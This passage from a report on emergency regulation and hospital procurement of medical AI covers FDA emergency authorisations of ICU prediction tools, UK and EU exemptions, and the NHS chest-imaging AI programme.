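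The last check needs some judgement, because the outline of the blacked-out area still shows the size and shape of the lungs, and a tube or an enlarged heart outside it can be a real sign that a patient is very ill. The software may also behave unpredictably on an image unlike any in its training data, or fail to process it, in which case the hospital can ask the supplier to run the check. It also helps to black out everything except the lungs. If the tool is detecting disease in the lungs, it should rank the patients in nearly the same order as it did with the full images.

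## Emergency authorisation and relaxed enforcement

In an emergency, regulators ask suppliers for less evidence, which leaves more of the checking to hospitals. The United States relaxed its rules for AI tools in two ways during COVID-19. After looking at evidence about a specific product, FDA could issue an Emergency Use Authorization (EUA), which gave temporary permission to supply that product for a stated use. FDA could also use enforcement discretion, which meant announcing that it would not enforce certain rules for a whole group of products. A maker could then add a COVID-19 function to cleared software without sending FDA anything.

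### The legal test for an EUA

FDA can issue an EUA only after the Secretary of Health and Human Services has declared that circumstances justify emergency use. For medical devices and COVID-19, the Secretary did so on 24 March 2020. In the letter authorising a product named CLEWICU, FDA (2020) set out the conclusions it then had to reach:

- The virus can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
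- It is "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective" for the stated use.
- The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

"May be effective" is a much lower bar than the "substantial equivalence" that ordinary 510(k) clearance requires.

The condition about alternatives is also easier to meet than it looks. FDA acknowledged that hospitals already had early warning scores, but held that these did not predict specific events such as the need for a ventilator. A tool could therefore meet the condition without outperforming the free National Early Warning Score. FDA's fact sheets for the two prediction tools it authorised do not compare either tool with such a score.

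### CLEWICU

CLEW Medical, an Israeli company, makes CLEWICU for intensive care units. The software analyses vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication and laboratory results. It warns staff when an adult is likely to need a breathing tube, or drugs to support a failing circulation, within the next eight hours. The FDA authorised it on 26 May 2020.

According to FDA's fact sheet for hospital staff, *Emergency Use of the CLEWICU System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), the company developed CLEWICU's models on records of patients treated at two University of Massachusetts hospitals between 2006 and 2017. It tested them on records from two WakeMed hospitals between December 2019 and March 2020. Neither set of records included anyone with COVID-19. FDA decided that limiting the software to COVID-19 patients would not be feasible, so hospitals could use it on any adult in intensive care.

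In the WakeMed test, CLEWICU caught 53.7% of the patients who went on to need a breathing tube, but only 4.7% of its warnings were correct, which would have given staff about 20 false warnings for each correct one. It did better at predicting the need for circulation drugs, catching 56.9% of the patients who needed them, with 18.5% of its warnings correct. Warnings this unreliable might still be useful if they only prompt a nurse to take a second look, but they are not reliable enough for deciding who should get the last ventilator.

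The FDA warned that the software's performance "decreases notably" when data are missing. Nurses have less time to record observations during a surge, so the software could be less accurate then. It also cannot predict sudden events such as a blood clot in the lungs, a common complication in severely ill COVID-19 patients.

A week after the authorisation, CLEW emailed FDA with corrections to its test results. FDA (2020) approved new performance tables on 30 June, in a letter that gives neither the old figures nor the new ones. The fact sheet quoted above is dated 15 June, so it probably contains the corrected figures. A hospital that printed the original in May needed someone to notice the change and replace the printed copy.

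CLEW (2021) announced in February that the FDA had given CLEWICU ordinary 510(k) clearance for predicting circulatory failure in adults. The company cited only the emergency authorisation for the model that predicts respiratory failure.

### COViage

Dascena, a San Francisco company, obtained an EUA for COViage on 24 September 2020. The tool predicted whether adults who had tested positive for COVID-19 during their hospital stay would need a ventilator or circulation drugs before discharge. It used only age, gender, pulse, temperature, breathing rate, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure (FDA, 2020). It did not use oxygen saturation, which was one of the most important inputs to Michigan's PICTURE model in COVID-19 patients.

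COViage scored each patient once, as soon as the record contained all seven values. Staff could not rerun it or change the threshold. A patient who arrived early in the illness with normal vital signs would be labelled "Not High Risk", and the label would stay the same even if the patient got worse a week later. A nurse would have to check the time beside the label to see how old it was.

FDA's *COViage Instructions for Use* give the tool's accuracy in patients admitted to three hospitals between 1 March and 3 June 2020. For ventilation, sensitivity was 72.0% and specificity 50.9%. The instructions do not give the number of patients, but the confidence intervals make it possible to work it out. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p measured in n patients is

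p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For sensitivity, the interval runs from 54.4% to 89.6%, which gives n = 25. The same calculation for specificity gives n = 161. The resulting counts also reproduce both published predictive values:

| | Needed a ventilator | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 18 | 79 | 97 |
| Labelled not high risk | 7 | 82 | 89 |
| Total | 25 | 161 | 186 |

The test of COViage's ventilation predictions therefore included only 25 ventilated patients, and the software missed seven of them. It labelled more than half of the patients high risk. Those patients had a 19% chance of ventilation, compared with 13% for patients overall and 8% for the rest. Staff saw only two categories, so the AUROC of the output they saw is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, or 0.61. The results for circulation drugs were almost the same.

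In *Emergency Use of the COViage System During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), FDA argued that the risk of missing a patient was low because the software "does not deliver negative alerts". This is unconvincing because the screen showed "Not High Risk" beside the patient's name, and seven of the 25 ventilated patients had that label. FDA was more convincing in the same document when it listed overreliance on the results as a risk and told hospitals not to base decisions on the software alone.

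Dascena also ran a trial on live patient data. *Prediction of respiratory decompensation in Covid-19 patients using machine learning* describes 197 patients admitted to five US health systems between 24 March and 4 May 2020. The algorithm had to predict who would need a ventilator within 24 hours of first being seen, a narrower task than predicting it for the whole stay.

This trial may not have tested the product that hospitals could later buy. Its ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry, *Respiratory Decompensation and Model for the Triage of COVID-19 Patients*, names COViage as the device but includes creatinine, a blood test result, among the data it analysed. The authorised version accepted no laboratory results. FDA's letter cites the stored records from three hospitals as its evidence and does not mention the trial.

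### The conditions and how long they last

FDA put nearly identical conditions on hospitals that used either tool. Hospitals had to give patients and staff the fact sheets, train every user to interpret the results, keep records of use, and report adverse events to the maker and to FDA. The makers could not advertise their tools as safe or effective. FDA waived its manufacturing quality rules for both tools and did not require the makers to file the usual reports when they corrected or withdrew a device.

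Neither letter required anyone to measure accuracy after installation. Each hospital was free to decide whether to test the tool on its own patients, and could meet every condition without doing so.

The authorisations have outlasted the public health emergency, which ended on 11 May 2023, because they depend on a separate declaration. FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* lists both products and includes a notice from November 2023 that existing COVID-19 device authorisations remain in effect. The evidence may no longer be current, however, as COViage's test patients fell ill in the first months of the pandemic, before vaccines and before doctors had settled on effective drugs.

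CLEWICU and COViage are the only products that FDA lists there under "Predictive Screening". Epic's Deterioration Index, a widely used risk score, is not on the list, so a hospital could not have assumed that a widely used score had been through even this lighter review.

### Changing cleared image software without review

On 23 April 2020, FDA issued an enforcement policy for imaging systems and the software that analyses their images. According to the passage quoted by AAPM, the American medical physicists' association, FDA would not object if a maker made "limited modifications to the indications or functionality of image analysis software" without submitting a 510(k) premarket notification. The changes had to address "urgent COVID-19 image analysis needs" during the declared emergency and could not "create an undue risk".

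Mezher (2020), in *FDA eases rules for imaging systems, fetal and maternal monitoring devices*, reports that makers could change their imaging software to outline and measure the lungs, identify and evaluate findings related to COVID-19, and help doctors monitor patients using measurements from the images. FDA recommended ways to validate and label the changes, but the maker decided whether a change was limited enough and whether it created undue risk.

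A company with cleared software for another lung disease could therefore have added a COVID-19 function and begun supplying it. The regulator had agreed to tolerate this kind of repurposed approval, in which the clearance would have been genuine but would not have covered the function the hospital wanted.

The policy addressed manufacturers and gave hospitals no checklist. To find out what FDA had reviewed, a hospital had to ask the supplier which functions were in the original clearance, which were new, and how the company had tested the new ones. It then had to test the new functions itself, because the company may have been the only one to have tested them.

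The FDA relaxed its rules on remote monitoring in a separate policy, which also had a section on decision-support software. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, one function described in that section was analysing a COVID-19 patient's temperature and heart rate to recommend extra monitoring or care.

The imaging policy ended in stages. FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) kept it in force for 180 days after the emergency ended. From 11 May 2023, makers had to follow the ordinary rules on reporting adverse events. From August, they also had to register their products and report corrections and withdrawals. The policy lapsed in November. Makers that wanted to keep supplying a changed product had to apply for clearance by then, and could continue supplying it while FDA considered the application.

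FDA said it was phasing the transition partly to "better understand the landscape of devices" that makers had supplied under these policies. Three years after relaxing the rules, it evidently did not fully know which devices were in use. Hospitals had to check their software for functions added during the pandemic and ask suppliers whether they had applied for clearance or planned to remove those functions.

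### The proposal to make the exemptions permanent

On 15 January 2021, five days before President Trump's first term ended, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to permanently exempt 83 types of moderate-risk device and one unclassified type from 510(k) review. These included software that detects suspicious areas on scans and software that moves urgent scans up the queue. The proposal came from HHS rather than from FDA, which is part of the department.

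HHS argued for exemption mostly on the grounds of cost and competition. Its *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* cites a 2010 survey in which companies reported spending an average of $31 million to bring a 510(k) product to market, $24 million of it on work related to FDA. Even if companies had overstated the FDA-related figure tenfold, HHS argued, $2.4 million was a real barrier to new firms. It also argued that review delays useful products, and that exempting low-risk ones would free FDA's staff to examine riskier devices.

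To show that the devices were safe, HHS counted adverse event reports in FDA's public database. It found 184 device types that fell under the pandemic policies and would normally need a 510(k). Of these, 110 had fewer than 100 reports in ten years, and 35 had none.

HHS acknowledged that users under-report problems and that the database cannot show how often a device fails. Report counts are especially unreliable for triage software, because a type of product with few users will have few reports, however poor it is, and staff may not recognise a wrong score as an incident.

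The proposal also went much further than the policy HHS claimed to be extending. For image analysis software, FDA had tolerated limited changes to products it had already cleared, but HHS wanted to let companies sell new products in the same categories without any review.

Radiology societies wrote to oppose the plan, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, and the Biden administration withdrew it on 16 April. HHS and FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021) gives the reasons. The agencies found no evidence that HHS had consulted or informed FDA before publishing the proposal. The list contained mismatched product codes and descriptions, and included a type of home ventilator. The agencies also stressed that the pandemic policies were non-binding statements about enforcement and had not changed makers' legal obligations.

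The withdrawal notice also sets out how FDA normally decides whether a type of device can skip review. One factor is whether users would readily detect a harmful change, by inspection or routine testing, before anyone was hurt. If they would not, the change must not materially increase the risk of injury, misdiagnosis or ineffective treatment. A worn cable could meet this standard, but a software update that lowers sensitivity from 90% to 75% probably would not.

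### A second attempt in 2025

A later petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, revived the idea in a narrower form and again covered triage software. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* dates the petition to 22 October 2025 and FDA's refusal to 1 April 2026. According to the American College of Radiology, the exemption would have let a maker that already had one cleared product of this kind launch a similar one without a 510(k), in exchange for monitoring it after launch.

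The petition argued that American rules are poorly suited to fast-changing software. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, makers often offer only part of their product in the United States because they seek clearance for narrowly defined tasks. American hospitals may therefore lack functions that European hospitals can use.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including ones built on new designs or data. It added that most imaging models had been trained only on stored records and that there were still relatively few trials on new patients.

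Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that FDA did not accept that one clearance shows a company can develop its next product properly, since each task needs its own data, expertise and method of establishing the correct answers. The agency looked back at every 510(k) it had cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put each one on hold at some stage, partly because of weak test methods or poor results. Many of these submissions came from companies with an earlier authorisation.

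Although FDA was describing its own work, that is good evidence that review catches problems before hospitals see them, but not that it catches all of them.

The petition had also claimed that radiologists readily notice changes in how such software performs. FDA answered that the patient's true condition may not be known until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. With triage software, a radiologist eventually reads the scan, but by then a delay may already have harmed the patient.

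FDA suggested that makers use a predetermined change control plan instead. As FDA (2024) describes it, the maker specifies in its original application the changes it intends to make, how it will validate them, and what effect they could have. If FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. This could let a company retrain its software faster in an epidemic, but only for changes it had foreseen, and it is unlikely to have foreseen retraining for a disease nobody had yet described.

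### British and European exemptions

The United Kingdom and the European Union call their equivalents derogations. Under the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, the MHRA can allow a company to supply a specific device without the usual conformity mark if this protects health. Article 59 of the EU's 2017 device regulation lets a national authority allow a specific device in its own country in the interest of public health or patient safety. The European Commission can then extend that permission across the Union for a limited time. This article took effect in April 2020, before most of the regulation.

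Unlike an EUA, neither derogation depends on a minister first declaring an emergency. The bigger difference for a hospital is that it can find out more about a product with an EUA. FDA published its letters, instructions and accuracy figures for CLEWICU and COViage, whereas the MHRA refused to release its evidence on the software in its dispute with Royal Bolton Hospital.

When a supplier offers a hospital a product under a derogation, the hospital should ask for the authorisation itself, check its expiry date and conditions, and get the test results directly. In England, the hospital's Clinical Safety Officer still has to sign off the safety assessment.

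### The rules for a new emergency in late 2026

In a new pandemic, the US FDA could issue emergency use authorisations once the Secretary of Health and Human Services had made a declaration for the new disease. COViage's existing authorisation would not apply, because it covers only patients with a positive COVID-19 test. The 2020 imaging policy has lapsed, so FDA would have to issue another before makers could again change cleared software without review.

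The exemption for decision-support software is unlikely to cover urgent triage. FDA narrowed its reading of that exemption in 2022, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022). Under the 24-hour limit on predictions in FDA's 2026 guidance, CLEWICU would be a device and, by the same reasoning, so would Epic's Deterioration Index. If FDA chooses not to act against an uncleared product, a hospital that uses it is using a tool that no regulator has assessed. The same is true if staff sort patients with a general-purpose chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical use.

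Great Britain still accepts CE-marked devices, so the limits of a European approval can also affect British hospitals. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required makers to monitor their devices in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days. Makers depend on hospitals to report wrong scores, so the rules will do little to expose errors in triage software unless staff compare its scores with patients' outcomes. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

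The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Makers will have to manage risks, document their training data, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. Hospitals will have to follow the maker's instructions, assign trained staff to supervise the tool, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Before first using the tool, public hospitals will also have to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights.

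None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by name, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside assessment under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. Triage software can belong to both groups, so a hospital signing a multi-year contract should ask which date the supplier is working to. If a pandemic began before the duties took effect, the device regulation and its derogation would still apply.

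The AI Act has its own derogation for exceptional reasons, including the protection of life and health. A national authority can allow the use of a high-risk system while its formal assessment is still under way, but only after concluding that the system meets the Act's requirements. On paper, this is stricter than FDA's "may be effective" standard. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and apply for authorisation afterwards, but hospitals cannot. For software that is also a medical device, the Act as adopted in 2024 leaves emergency exemptions to the device regulation, so the hospital would need permission under Article 59 of that regulation.

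## The English NHS programme to buy chest-imaging AI

An emergency exemption shortens only the regulatory part of a purchase. The hospital still has to choose a product, sign a contract, connect the software and train its staff. England has unusually good records of how long those steps take outside an emergency, because researchers followed a national programme while hospitals were still buying the software.

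In the summer of 2023, NHS England, which runs the country's health service, launched the £21 million AI Diagnostic Fund to buy software that reads chest X-rays or CT scans. The fund was mainly meant to find lung cancer sooner and shorten the queue of unread scans. The money went to 66 of the 124 acute trusts that run England's general hospitals, with an average of about £320,000 each. The trusts bought the software through 12 imaging networks, regional groups that work together on radiology, and each trust had to use the product its network chose.

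A team from University College London, the University of Cambridge and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, evaluated the programme. Its first paper was *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, and Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026) followed with a longer account, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*. During 2024 the researchers held 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and training sessions, and read 166 documents. They covered ten networks and looked closely at six trusts in three of them. Two other networks did not take part in the study, one because it had joined the programme late and the other because problems with its own installation left it no time. The findings therefore probably understate how hard deployment can be.

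Nine of the ten networks wanted software for X-rays and one for CT scans. Eight planned to use it to move urgent scans up the queue. Staff were supposed to read each scan themselves before looking at the software's findings. This was more cautious than the approach at Royal Bolton, where doctors could act on a score before any radiologist had seen the X-ray.

### Time taken against the plan

NHS England expected contracts by November 2023 and working software by December, in time for the winter. The three networks studied in depth missed both dates by months.

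| | Contract signed | First trust using the software | Contract late by | First use late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | November 2023 | December 2023 | | |
| Network A | March 2024 | September 2024 | 4 months | 9 months |
| Network B | May 2024 | July 2024 | 6 months | 7 months |
| Network C | September 2024 | January 2025 | 10 months | 13 months |

First use was a combined 29 months late across the three networks, with 20 of those months lost before contracts were signed. The plan allowed only one month between signing and first use, but this step took two to six months. The first trust in each network started using the AI 12 to 18 months after the fund launched in July 2023.

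By November 2024, when the first phase of the evaluation ended, 24 of the programme's 66 trusts (36%) were using the software. By June 2025, 43 were (65%). Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), written by the consultancy KPMG, puts the number at 64 in July 2026, more than two and a half years after the planned start, with the software supporting one in three chest X-rays in England.

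A trust could go live with the software for only some of its patients. In September 2024, the Royal Surrey County Hospital began using it for patients referred by general practitioners, and in March 2025 it added its emergency department, according to the Society of Radiographers' *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*. In a pandemic, a hospital would probably have to start with the emergency department.

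### What the trusts got for the effort

Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) discusses results from the second phase. Where the researchers could measure it, the software had prioritised about 90% of the images that turned out to be highly suspicious for cancer and left the rest in the ordinary queue. Some trusts followed up more patients than before and others fewer, and the researchers could not tell why. The costs were modest for a radiology department, though the records had gaps, and the gain in patients' health was negligible.

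In June 2026 the government promised £20 million to bring chest-imaging AI to every trust in England by 2029. The Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) credits the software with a faster diagnosis or all-clear for more than four million people. The department says radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with "eight days for the most complex cases previously". This appears to compare an average with a figure for the hardest cases, so it may not show any improvement. Even a fair before-and-after comparison would be difficult, because Ramsay and colleagues found that other changes, such as reorganised reporting, were already reducing backlogs at some sites before the software was switched on. LungIMPACT, which avoided this problem by randomising days, found that faster reports did not lead to faster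 diagnoses.

### Which delays protected patients

The evaluation describes many causes of delay but rarely gives the number of weeks each one added, so readers cannot work out how fast a safe purchase could have been without the paperwork. They can still sort the steps by what a hospital would lose if it skipped them.

| Step | Purpose | What England could prepare nationally |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on past scans, then a silent trial | Protects patients | The method and the analysis software, but each hospital has to run the test |
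| Hazard log and safety case | Protects patients | A standard version for each product, to which the hospital adds its own risks |
| Staff training | Protects patients | The teaching material and practice cases |
| Comparing bids | Protects patients once, administrative when repeated | All of it |
| Answering losing suppliers | Administrative | All of it |
| Contract terms and signatures | Administrative | All of it, including prices |
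| Governance forms | Administrative | One set of forms, if trusts agree to accept it |
| Connecting to local IT | Administrative, except for checking that results reach the right patient | A tested connection for each common imaging system |

At one site, the hazard assessment identified a risk that untrained staff would use the software, because the trust did not control individual users' access to its imaging system. The trust decided to keep a formal log of who had been trained. Staff recognised that this would be much harder to manage safely in an emergency department, where the system has more users and they change more often.

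Some staff also needed more training time than they got. Eight networks planned to train "super users" who would then teach their colleagues. Some people still did not feel confident after their session and had wanted to practise on cases. One reporting radiographer had heard of an online training package but had not had time to look for it.

The way the networks compared bids is harder to defend, because repeating the work in ten places is unlikely to have made the choice proportionately safer. The ten networks received an average of 6.6 bids each, or about 66 in all, from 16 suppliers, so panels in different parts of England read each company's claims about four times on average. Nine networks had made their choice by the end of the study, and between them they chose only two suppliers. Some panel members doubted their ability to tell the bids apart, and the volume of technical documents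 made it easier to miss something important.

Losing suppliers then contacted every network. Some only wanted feedback, but others alleged bias or brought legal challenges. One radiologist told the researchers that the selection had been quick and the challenges were the "lengthiest bit". Networks also had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. In some networks, a lead trust signed a contract that the other trusts agreed to adopt, while elsewhere each trust did its own contracting. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* reports a resulting delay of several weeks.

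After that, each trust had its own approval forms, and many would not or could not process forms in another format. Some of the committees met infrequently. In one trust, the Clinical Safety Officer went through the hazard documents during an extended project meeting. This sped up approval mostly by reducing the wait for a meeting, since the review still took place.

One radiologist complained that the safety sign-off went through several committees without changing anything, and called it "just a necessary hurdle". If a review changes nothing, the plan may already have been sound, or the committee may not have examined it closely. Either way, a hospital in a hurry should keep the hazard log but have fewer committees read it.

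IT caused trouble mainly because trusts had different systems for storing images and for managing radiology requests and reports, so staff often had to repeat the work of connecting the AI at each one. One network had already bought a single image store for all its trusts, and a radiologist there said a colleague had likened the project to "skateboarding on concrete", compared with gravel elsewhere. Another network used the programme to move its trusts onto a common system, which delayed the AI but should make the next installation easier.

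### What to settle before an emergency

Some of the work was already done nationally. Suppliers could bid only after being accepted onto a central purchasing framework, which required evidence on device regulation, cybersecurity and their capacity to install software at several sites. NHS England also gave the networks a template for their specifications and held weekly meetings. Ramsay and colleagues suggest considering buying the tools themselves nationally, which could free the networks to help trusts install them.

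A national purchase concentrates risk, which is the strongest reason for caution. One supplier in the programme went bankrupt, and the trust using its software had to stop. If every hospital had depended on that company, they would all have lost the tool at the same time. A hidden fault in the only approved product would also affect every hospital at once. Keeping two or more suppliers under contract would reduce both risks and still avoid ten separate competitions.

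An advance contract also cannot establish that a tool works for a disease that does not yet exist. It could settle the price, liability, data protection terms and technical connection, and oblige the supplier to hand over test results for any new function. Each hospital would then have to do the local test, the hazard log and the training during the emergency, and a hospital with two weeks to spare should spend them on those steps.

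### The NHS safety standards

In England, the clinical risk management standard DCB0129 applies to the makers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. Both date from 2009, and NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the 2018 versions as current. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, each standard requires a named Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration. A purchase therefore involves two officers, one working for the supplier and one for the hospital.

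*What is DCB0160*, by 8fold Governance, a consultancy in this field, describes the hospital's responsibilities. The hospital writes a risk management plan and keeps a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient. It then summarises the system's safety in a report that senior management has to approve. Once the software is in use, the hospital records incidents and near misses and keeps the log up to date.

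For a triage tool, one entry in the log might be that the software fails to process an X-ray, leaving an urgent scan in the ordinary queue. The entry would give the likely causes, how badly a patient could be hurt and what the hospital will do about it, such as checking every hour for scans without a result. Device makers often have their own risk file under an international standard, ISO 14971, which *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) compares with the NHS standards. A hospital can use the maker's file as a starting point but still needs its own log, because the maker cannot know who watches the queue at that hospital overnight.

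The standards have less legal force than their wording suggests, because NHS bodies must "have regard to" them but don't have to comply. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow binding standards, including for IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use those powers only in future revisions. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 identified important gaps, including AI governance. Participants also wanted better monitoring after installation and thought the existing compliance checks were insufficient. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. Under the 2018 versions, if a hospital skipped its hazard log in an emergency, the omission might well go unnoticed until a patient was harmed.

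### The 2020 buyer's guide

The guide by Joshi and Cushnan, which replaced the NHS's first checklist in September 2020, covers the whole purchase. Its ten questions range from whether AI is the right solution to who is liable if something goes wrong. The guide is meant for packaged products, though Joshi and Cushnan warn that even these need adapting to each organisation.

Several of the guide's recommendations would have helped with the cases of 2020. It advises buyers to ask for tests on data the model has not seen, and to compare the results with the existing product or human decision that the tool will replace or support. It also advises them to ask for contacts at other organisations that have installed the tool, find out how the supplier will respond if accuracy drifts, and plan from the outset how to take the tool out of service. It calls the AUROC a helpful measure but also tells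 buyers to look closely at the threshold.

The guide's questions are useful only to people who can judge the answers. Three years after it came out, members of the fund's selection panels were still unsure how to compare suppliers.

### The technical staff and their work

Five kinds of specialist are needed to judge those answers, and most of them have to be involved before the hospital signs anything.

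| Job | What they check | When to consult them |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging-system manager | The right scans reach the software, and the results return to the right patient's record | Before choosing a product |
| Medical physicist | Images from each scanner are of the type and quality the software needs | Before the test on past scans, and whenever a scanner or its settings change |
| Data scientist | Accuracy on local patients, the choice of threshold, and any change over time | When writing the requirements, and for as long as the tool is in use |
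| Clinical Safety Officer | How the software and the people using it could harm patients, and whether the precautions are adequate | Before the contract, and again before first use |
| Security and information-governance leads | Where patients' data go, who can see them and on what legal basis | Before any data leave the hospital |

A hospital that doesn't consult its imaging-system manager can choose a product that doesn't fit its systems. The fund's panels reported that suppliers often ignored the local IT described in the specification when they drew their connection diagrams, and suggested that a demonstration on the trust's own system would have helped. The manager is also most likely to notice scans that the software could not read. Ramsay and colleagues think trusts probably do not record these failures, although the suppliers may.

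The researchers list three imaging-system staff and one data analyst among their interviewees, but no medical physicist. The image models of 2020 show why involving one could help. In Lima, for example, a physicist could have checked whether the X-ray machines or their settings explained COVID-Net's uneven results. Without a physicist, a hospital that replaces a scanner might mistakenly attribute a drop in the tool's accuracy to its patients.

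The shortage of data staff is better documented. All trusts had to report how their chest imaging was performing before the software arrived, and seven of the ten networks had difficulty producing the figures quickly. Only eight of the 11 networks counted in the longer report submitted any figures, and some of those were incomplete. A radiologist explained that trusts do not usually have permanent analysts for this work. The Nuffield Trust researchers were surprised that many trusts were so poorly equipped to monitor the software, and that this had apparently played no part in deciding which sites received money.

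This matters most for the threshold. Ramsay and colleagues expect trusts to adjust it in the early stages to control demand for further scans. Raising the threshold visibly shortens the queue for CT, but it also misses more patients, and nobody notices unless someone calculates how many. During a surge, a hospital short of beds would be under even more pressure to raise it.

The Clinical Safety Officer combines the technical findings and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable enough to recommend going ahead. Without this officer, each specialist can approve their own part while nobody examines dangers that arise from how the parts interact. The officer should also agree in advance who may switch the tool off, as Michigan's committee did with its sepsis alert. The programme set aside no money for this work. Ramsay and colleagues note that it usually takes a lot of specialist time,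 and that existing staff did it alongside their other duties.

A hospital may need to send scans to a supplier for the first test, and it cannot do so lawfully without the right agreements. Security and information-governance leads are therefore needed early, although they are easy to leave until last because they seem only to slow things down. In their guide, Joshi and Cushnan ask for a map of every data flow, a written contract with any company that processes the data, and a formal impact assessment if the data could identify patients. In the fund's networks, late agreements of this kind limited the data staff could collect and link.

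The clearest finding about workload is that trusts with a dedicated project manager made faster progress. Elsewhere, radiographers, radiology managers or the people who ran the imaging system did the job on top of their normal work. One reporting radiographer at a trust without a project manager said, "We're making it up as we're going along." According to the Nuffield Trust researchers, some staff were taken off their regular duties entirely, and in some cases their inexperience delayed the software's introduction. In a pandemic, radiographers would have less time for this role because they would be busy taking X-rays.

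### Hospitals without these specialists

One objection is that a small hospital has no data scientist or medical physicist to spare and may struggle even to find a safety officer. 8fold Governance's *Expert insights clinical safety in demand by regulators providers* describes a shortage of trained and experienced safety officers across the NHS. The company has a commercial interest in reporting a shortage, but its claim is consistent with the evaluation's account of staff doing unfamiliar work on top of their own jobs.

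Regions can share some of these people, and the fund provides evidence that sharing them works. One network collected the baseline data centrally because its trusts could not realistically have done it themselves. Other networks lent project managers to trusts that had none, and networks with experience of buying AI passed their documents to those without. Safety officers can also work for several organisations. Safehand says in *What is a Clinical Safety Officer?*, an advertisement for its own service, that its clinicians act for more than 160 manufacturers and care organisations.

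Sharing worked less well where each trust insisted on its own procedures. A radiologist said this was why one network's attempt to have a single trust do the governance work for all had failed. Network staff also had limited time to manage projects at several trusts at once, and in a pandemic every trust would want them in the same fortnight. The fund had five or six trusts per network. If a shared safety officer needed two days at each, six trusts would take 12 working days, or more than two weeks. If all the trusts agreed on a standard hazard log beforehand, the officer would need to examine only the local risks.

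Local staff still have to do some of the work. One network accepted a trust only if it could name a local champion, ideally a consultant, who would take charge of the software there and get it through the trust's approvals. An analyst shared between trusts can calculate remotely how many patients a tool has missed, but needs someone on site who knows about local changes, such as a new X-ray machine.

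## Language models and purpose-built tools for sorting emergency patients

The English programme bought software that analyses images, but in a pandemic a nurse has to rank most patients before anyone has taken an X-ray. Suppliers now offer AI for this earlier step. Some of these tools are purpose-built models, which take a fixed list of measurements and return a level of urgency, and others are language models, which take whatever text a nurse or patient types.

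### Purpose-built models for triage nurses

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a purpose-built tool that three emergency departments in one American health system introduced between May 2021 and April 2023. It uses the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint, existing medical problems and five vital signs to estimate the chances of critical care (a move to intensive care, or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. If the chance of critical care or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2 on the Emergency Severity Index. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5, depending on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation and a short explanation within seconds, and can overrule the recommendation.

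The study compared the 180 days before each site received the tool with the 180 days after. In the figures below, the combined share at levels 1 and 2 is 100% minus the shares at the other levels.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
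| Visits | 81,464 | 89,259 |

After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool. Much of the gain probably came from patients whom nurses now rated less urgent and could send to a fast-track area. Under-triage would do harm in this same group, so a buyer needs to know how many of the extra level 4 and 5 patients turned out to be seriously ill. Levin and colleagues' analysis covers time and money, and some of its authors work for the manufacturer.

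The 9.6% rise in visits is also too large to be due to the tool alone. If the departments' capacity stayed the same, 5% shorter stays would make room for only about 5% more patients. The rest of the rise may have come from patients returning to hospitals after the first years of COVID-19.

A buyer should be equally careful with the financial case, because it depends on how the hospital counts its costs. If a busy hospital treats most of its costs as fixed, a tool that speeds up care by 5% pays for itself at a price of up to $66.02 a visit. If the hospital assumes that each extra patient costs as much as the average one, the maximum price is $4.69 a visit.

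In a pandemic, the tool is weakest when it recommends levels 3 to 5. It learns from past patients who is likely to be admitted, but a hospital that is short of beds admits different people. A patient who would have stayed overnight in 2019 might go home with an oxygen monitor during a surge, while the model still predicts admission. Those predictions would be wrong even if the new disease resembled an old one.

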